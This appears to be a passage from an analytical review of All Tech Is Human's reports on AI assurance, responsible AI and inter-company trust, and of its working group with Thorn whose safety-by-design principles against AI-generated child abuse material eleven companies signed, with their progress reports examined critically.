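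Participants saw assurance as a way to earn public trust, since many people think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. They also thought it could help organisations that buy AI systems without understanding them. The most practical suggestion in the passages Tweed and Polgar quote from the summary report is risk tiering, which assigns a level of risk to each use of AI. A board could then demand much more evidence for a system that screens loan applicants than for a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The summary mostly raises questions about AI agents, which can take actions without a person approving each one. One question is what fairness means for a voice agent working in several languages.

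The workshop's design favoured a positive view of assurance. The first guiding question in All Tech Is Human's *AI Assurance Ecosystem Workshop held in London on July 17, 2025* (2025) was how to turn assurance into a "strategic advantage". The other four covered regulation, the business case, building momentum and next steps, and none was about whether assurance prevents harm. The discussion was also held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak frankly, but readers cannot tell whether a claim came from a regulator or from someone selling assurance.

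Both partners, the trade association techUK and the advisory firm Trilligent, had reasons to want AI assurance to grow. techUK writes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it will lead the industry group of a UK consortium on assurance and connect firms that build assurance tools with possible buyers. How much either partner contributed to the summary is not public.

In 2025 All Tech Is Human also collected views from 275 people through an online form for those interested in AI governance. Tweed and Polgar group the answers into ten concerns: slow and fragmented regulation, political pressure, international differences, concentrated power, weak accountability, harm to individuals, harm to society, growing complexity, poor public engagement, and policies that nobody carries out. They consider regulation the most pressing but do not say how many people raised each concern,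 so readers cannot check the ranking. The respondents chose to fill in the form, so they are a poor guide to the profession as a whole.

The individual comments are often sharper than the categories. Michael L. Bąk, a fellow at New York University, objects to the power of large technology companies in rich countries and of the non-profits and think tanks that lead the debate on AI governance. All Tech Is Human fits the latter description. An AI policy manager at a global technology company worries that product teams treat safety as "a blocker" and reduce it to a box to tick, a problem that *The Business Case for AI Ethics* was meant to help with four years earlier.

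Tweed and Polgar conclude that a lack of trust connects the ten concerns. This is their interpretation, since trust is not one of the ten.

### The *Responsible AI Impact Report*

The 2025 *Responsible AI Impact Report* reviews work by civil society organisations on a wider range of issues. The risks it covers include AI that helps people make biological weapons, the poisoning of training data, fraud, manipulated media, biased face recognition and psychological harm from AI companions. It argues that the most advanced models and AI agents worsen existing dangers and show that current safeguards are inadequate.

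The safeguards it favours are common technical standards, records kept throughout a system's life, independent audits, tests that reflect the needs of particular communities, and red-teaming by people from different parts of the world. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Impact Report* page sets six priorities for 2026:

- strengthen regulation based on rights, despite pressure to deregulate
- expand assurance that produces evidence auditors can use
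- give non-profits and public agencies more capacity
- protect the integrity of information
- guide the governance of AI companions
- expand shared "Public AI" infrastructure, designed for collective benefit

These priorities are the authors' judgement, and most of the report's evidence comes from the organisations it cites. Fast Forward, which supports technology non-profits, found that 71 per cent of the AI-using non-profits that answered its survey had ways to assess and reduce AI risks, while 41 per cent said a lack of technical staff held them back. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, recommends software that monitors an AI agent as it works and can stop it or call in a human. This recommendation is more specific than any of the six priorities, because a developer could build the software and test whether it catches failures.

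All Tech Is Human presents the work it highlights as some of the most influential in the field. It names its contributors and more than 40 of the organisations it cites, including itself, but does not explain how it chose them or give criteria for measuring influence. Several of those quoted are describing their own projects. Merve Hickok, a contributor to the report, calls the annual index from Hickok's own Center for AI and Digital Policy "the most comprehensive and trusted source" of its kind. The report is therefore useful for finding relevant work, but it is weak evidence of which work had the most effect.

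The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the report, is among the organisations cited, and supplied a quotation from its president, Vilas Dhar, praising the work the report describes. All Tech Is Human does not credit Dhar with contributions or feedback, and the credits do not mention any review by the foundation.

The guide to AI companions and chatbots, also from 2025, covers one of the six priorities in more detail. Rose Guingrich and Sandra Khalil, the organisation's associate director, combine perspectives from design, law, psychology, ethics and sociology, and offer resources and guidance on trade-offs and best practices. All Tech Is Human calls its work on the subject "an ongoing initiative" and invites further ideas. The guide is best read as an introduction by informed authors, since the organisation does not present it as a new study of how companions affect their users.

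### Trust between companies

After the two workshops, Tweed and Polgar announced a framework for trust between the parties that build, use, regulate and live with AI. *Building Inter-party Trust in AI*, All Tech Is Human's 2026 paper with Mastercard, applies the idea to companies that depend on one another's systems. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with software from a supplier, which built it on a third company's model. The bank has to answer to its customers, but both it and the supplier may know little about how the model was trained or when it last changed.

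The paper looks for a solution in the three areas named in its subtitle, which are procurement, disclosure and verification. In the example, the bank could set conditions before it buys, the supplier would have to reveal certain facts, and someone would check those facts. The paper also covers shared baselines for trust, ways to evaluate the risks of outside suppliers, and oversight across company boundaries. A shared baseline could save a supplier from answering a different questionnaire for every customer.

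Verification is the hardest part, because a supplier has reasons to keep its methods secret and a buyer may lack the skill to test them. The paper's approach to verification differs from that of Dotan's later research with Carnegie Mellon University on AI purchasing by local governments. In TechBetter's *New research*, Dotan argues that the documents in which suppliers describe their own systems should be used to build trust, not as proof of compliance or quality. Buyers could combine the two approaches by using suppliers' disclosures to start the discussion, then adding independent checks where a mistake would be serious.

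Mastercard's influence is more direct than IBM's was, because All Tech Is Human presents the paper as a joint work. John Hearty, Mastercard's vice-president for AI governance, had already spoken on a panel that Tweed moderated, as noted in All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit Recap*. Mastercard also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its separate paper, *Building trust and security in agentic commerce*, proposes a "chain of trust" for purchases by AI agents, and the download page invites readers to book a demonstration. The joint proposals may still be sound, and a payments company knows a good deal about getting businesses to rely on one another. But All Tech Is Human calls the joint paper a "strategic blueprint" and mentions no trial of its methods, so the proposals rest on the partners' judgement.

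The intended readers are governance staff, executives, policymakers, purchasing officers and technologists. Tweed and Polgar had a broader group in mind that included the public. A loan applicant whom the software turns down is not a party to the contract between the bank and its supplier, and better disclosure between the two companies helps that person only if one of them also has to explain the decision.

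## How were the reports received, and what did they change?

All Tech Is Human's reports have received notices and listings but very little independent assessment. The clearest practical result came instead from an expert working group that the organisation set up with the child-protection group Thorn in 2023. Eleven AI companies have signed the working group's principles on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and several have published figures on what they have done since.

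### Notices, listings and reviews

Much of the attention to the reports comes from institutions whose own people took part. Barnard College and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, both posted notices about their colleagues' contributions. These notices confirm that someone contributed and help a report find readers, but they are not reviews.

The Benton Institute, a US non-profit for communications policy, has a *David Polgar* page that reprints the opening of Polgar's announcement of the Thorn project. Other coverage, such as Built In's careers article and the Siegel Family Endowment's interview with Watson, comes from people close to the organisation.

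It is harder to trace how scholars, teachers and policymakers use the reports, because All Tech Is Human publishes no figures on this. Citation counts would probably understate their use, since the reports mostly compile other people's findings and a careful researcher would cite the original study. There is no clear case of a law or company policy that began with one of the volunteer reports.

No full independent review of any of the reports appears to exist. The most detailed criticism is the response to the encryption paper by Muffett, who was consulted for the paper. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT and a more distant observer, compares the technology industry to a religion and treats All Tech Is Human as a tech-ethics "congregation". The comparison suits an organisation that wants people to keep meeting around shared values, but such a group may tend to attract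 people who already hold them. The comparison is a judgement about the community, so it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate or useful.

### The working group with Thorn

Thorn is a US non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Thorn and All Tech Is Human organised the group in July 2023 with representatives of leading generative AI companies, according to *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, Thorn's comment to NIST. The members were to agree on measures against the use of generative AI to sexually exploit children, and then endorse them. The organisers were therefore collecting commitments from companies while they finished the paper.

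Thorn led the work. In *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, Polgar (2024) names Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff as the group's leader and describes himself as a participant. The paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), credits 14 people. Four work for Thorn and come first in the recommended citation, three represent All Tech Is Human (Polgar, Tweed and Renee Cummings), and seven come from companies.

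All Tech Is Human's own contribution is harder to isolate. It co-organised the group, helped to write the paper and promoted the result. Its contacts may also have helped. Julie Inman-Grant, the Australian regulator whose safety-by-design guidance the paper cites, had given an interview for *Improving Social Media* and attended a roundtable on the subject at All Tech Is Human's office in 2023. Inman-Grant's agency later reviewed the paper. This doesn't prove that the interview led to the review, but the organisation hopes to create lasting relationships of this kind.

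Thorn and All Tech Is Human do not always share the credit. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* names both, but in a brochure for AI companies, Thorn (2026) writes that "our team" convened the firms.

### What the principles ask for

Safety by design means building protections into a product from the start instead of adding them after harm occurs. The paper applies this to three stages of an AI model's life.

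During development, companies should keep abuse material out of training data. They should also keep images of children separate from adult sexual content, because some models can combine things they learned separately. They should test repeatedly, within the law, whether a model can be misused, and mark its output as AI-generated, because realistic fakes slow down police who are searching huge numbers of images for children in danger now.

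At deployment, companies should assess a model before they release or host it, block attempts at misuse, give users a way to report problems and publish the safety steps they took. During maintenance, they should remove abusive models and services from platforms and search results, and keep up with new forms of misuse.

The recommendations are much more specific than those in the volunteer reports. The paper specifies which kinds of company each one applies to, such as developers, model hosts or search engines, and whether it suits closed or openly released models. A company can check every request to a closed model, for example, but not to one that people have downloaded. The paper also rates the likely impact of each measure. It calls an explicit written ban on AI-generated abuse material "incremental", which is realistic because a rule has limited effect without enforcement.

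The paper acknowledges that it leans towards the perspective of richer countries and omits app stores, domain registrars and suppliers of computing power. Another weakness is that it lists third-party audits under "further opportunities", as something companies could do, rather than among its main recommendations.

### Who signed

Thorn (2024) announced that ten companies made the commitments in April 2024. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed, as did the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Mistral AI and two smaller firms, Civitai and Metaphysic. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm, promised to help its clients meet the principles. Every signatory also agreed to publish its progress.

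Six of the ten original signatories, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, are not among the paper's authors. Hugging Face, a large host of AI models, and the developer Inflection helped write the paper but are not on the list of signatories. Polgar wrote in April 2024 that more companies would join "over the coming weeks", but the October 2025 progress report lists only one new signatory, Invoke.

The principles have had some influence beyond their signatories. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* calls the principles an industry standard and describes the AI video company's practices as closely aligned with them. Runway can make that comparison without taking on the signatories' duty to report.

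### What the companies reported

According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that signatories report every three months. Only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, three of the smaller signatories, agreed. The others chose to report annually, and Thorn later moved all signatories to that schedule.

The quarterly reports are useful because they list unfinished work. Thorn's progress page (2025) noted in July 2024 that Civitai, which hosts models made by other people, still had to start assessing models for child safety before hosting them. In October Civitai reported no further progress and cited other priorities. By January 2025 it had banned 17,436 accounts and removed 183 models designed to produce abuse material, but it had still not started the assessments. Metaphysic, which makes AI video effects for film studios, reported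 no new progress in October or January.

Invoke had reported 73 prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. Over the same period it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, so the increase could reflect better detection, more misuse or both.

Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, published the first annual report, which covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could complete a survey, refer readers to their existing transparency reports, or do both. The answers on development vary widely in detail:

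| Company | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Google | Wrote over 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Tested all its generative models for this kind of misuse |
| Meta | Filtered training data and tested models, but said US law limits such testing |
| Mistral AI | Checked 100% of its datasets |
| OpenAI | Takes steps to remove abuse material from training data, with no figures |

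Mistral AI's figure shows why the definitions matter. According to a footnote, the figure covers filtering for adult content in general, which can miss abuse material that does not look like ordinary pornography. The company did what it reported, but the percentage suggests a more complete check than the company made.

Thorn did not audit any of this information, and it published an analysis of the gaps between promises and actions only for companies that agreed to one. The part on development includes this analysis for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Readers can therefore learn more about the failings of some small companies than about those of the largest.

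Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the year, counts hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content and hundreds of removed models. It concludes that the approach "is effective" when companies apply it rigorously. The numbers show that companies acted, but they are not enough to support that conclusion. A count of blocked attempts leaves out the attempts that succeeded, and nobody has compared the signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Some of this work would probably have happened anyway, since US law already requires many online services to report abuse material they find.

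Thorn is more cautious about the problems that remain. People can easily strip simple labels from AI-generated images, and almost no openly released models include such marking. Model hosts and search engines do not consistently check for abusive tools. Thorn also recommends specialised detection software. This advice may well be right, given the problem with general adult-content filters, but Thorn has an interest in it because it supplies such software.

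The Internet Watch Foundation, or IWF (2026), found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. Commitments from eleven companies have not been enough to reverse the trend, but this does not prove that the principles failed. The figures do not identify which companies' models produced the images, and offenders often use openly shared models that nobody can withdraw.

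In May 2026 Thorn's progress page still had only the first annual report, and a second does not appear to have followed since.

### Standards and government guidance

Thorn has tried to turn the principles into something outsiders can check. It led the creation of a working group at IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. IEEE authorised the project in March 2024, with Michael Simpson, one of the paper's Thorn authors, as chair. The members voted in September 2025 to send their draft to ballot. It was not among the new standards that IEEE (2026) approved between June and 17 September 2026, and in August IEEE still listed it as a project. The document is a recommended practice, so companies could ignore it even after approval. It would mainly help by giving auditors an agreed text to work from.

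The influence on governments is less certain. Thorn says it gave NIST early feedback on guidance about AI-generated content and helped secure provisions on abuse material in the EU's 2025 code of practice for AI. The submission to NIST confirms that Thorn presented the group's recommendations, but many organisations contributed to the guidance and the code, and the account of what changed as a result is Thorn's own.

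A firmer example is the safety protocol that Thorn wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and announced in December 2025 (Thorn, 2025). It covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation, and Thorn presents it as an extension of the principles. Thorn was also among the organisations that gave feedback on the policy proposals in OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). Thorn has done most of the visible follow-up, and its protocol announcement mentions All Tech Is Human only as the partner that helped to launch the original initiative.

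### Open and expert groups compared

The working group with Thorn differed from the volunteer groups in almost every respect that affects whether a report leads to action.

| | Open volunteer groups | Expert group with Thorn |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Newcomers and practitioners, often over 100 by the organisation's count | Company representatives and specialists |
| Task | Survey a broad field | Agree on measures against one kind of harm |
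| Product | A free report, mostly interviews and listings | A paper, principles and public commitments |
| Follow-up | New editions of some reports | Progress reports and a draft standard |

The group's membership probably mattered most. Any volunteer can recommend that model hosts check the models they host, but Civitai's representative could take that recommendation back to the company that had to carry it out. The narrow task also helped, because the group could name a responsible party for each measure.

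The subject also made agreement unusually easy. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, and no AI company wants a reputation for producing it, so the group shared a goal from the start and could focus on methods. The encryption project, where specialists disagreed about scanning, ended with a call for more dialogue. Expert groups are therefore unlikely to achieve as much on contested subjects such as political speech.

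### Objections and the organisation's answers

The main objection to the volunteer reports is that they cover many topics without demanding much. All Tech Is Human answers that bringing people together is itself the aim. *Responsible Tech Summit*, the announcement of its October 2026 event, promises a day of "dialogue, collaboration, and action", and Polgar counts widening the routes into technology work as part of the group's mission. This is a good defence of the career guides and interviews, which can help a newcomer even if no policy changes, but a weaker one of the chapters that advise governments and platforms.

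The organisation's reliance on foundations and corporate partners raises a different concern. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, for example, also supported Thorn's part of the AI project. The organisation replies that a neutral forum is useful only if companies take part. The Thorn project partly supports this, since Civitai helped to write the paper and its unmet commitments were still published. But the companies also decided how often to report and whether to accept a gap analysis, so their cooperation came with weaker scrutiny.

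Polgar's seat on TikTok's advisory council raises the same question about one person. Nothing in the public record shows that the seat changed a report, and the organisation welcomes this kind of contact with platforms. But a neutral host also has to look neutral to TikTok's critics, so the seat is worth disclosing in any report that covers TikTok.

The hardest objection to answer is that there is no published measure of All Tech Is Human's effect. The organisation counts members, contributors and applications, which measure its size. Building a community and helping people start careers are legitimate aims, but they can be measured too. The organisation could ask former volunteers whether they found work in the field, and compare them with people who applied to its programmes but did not take part.
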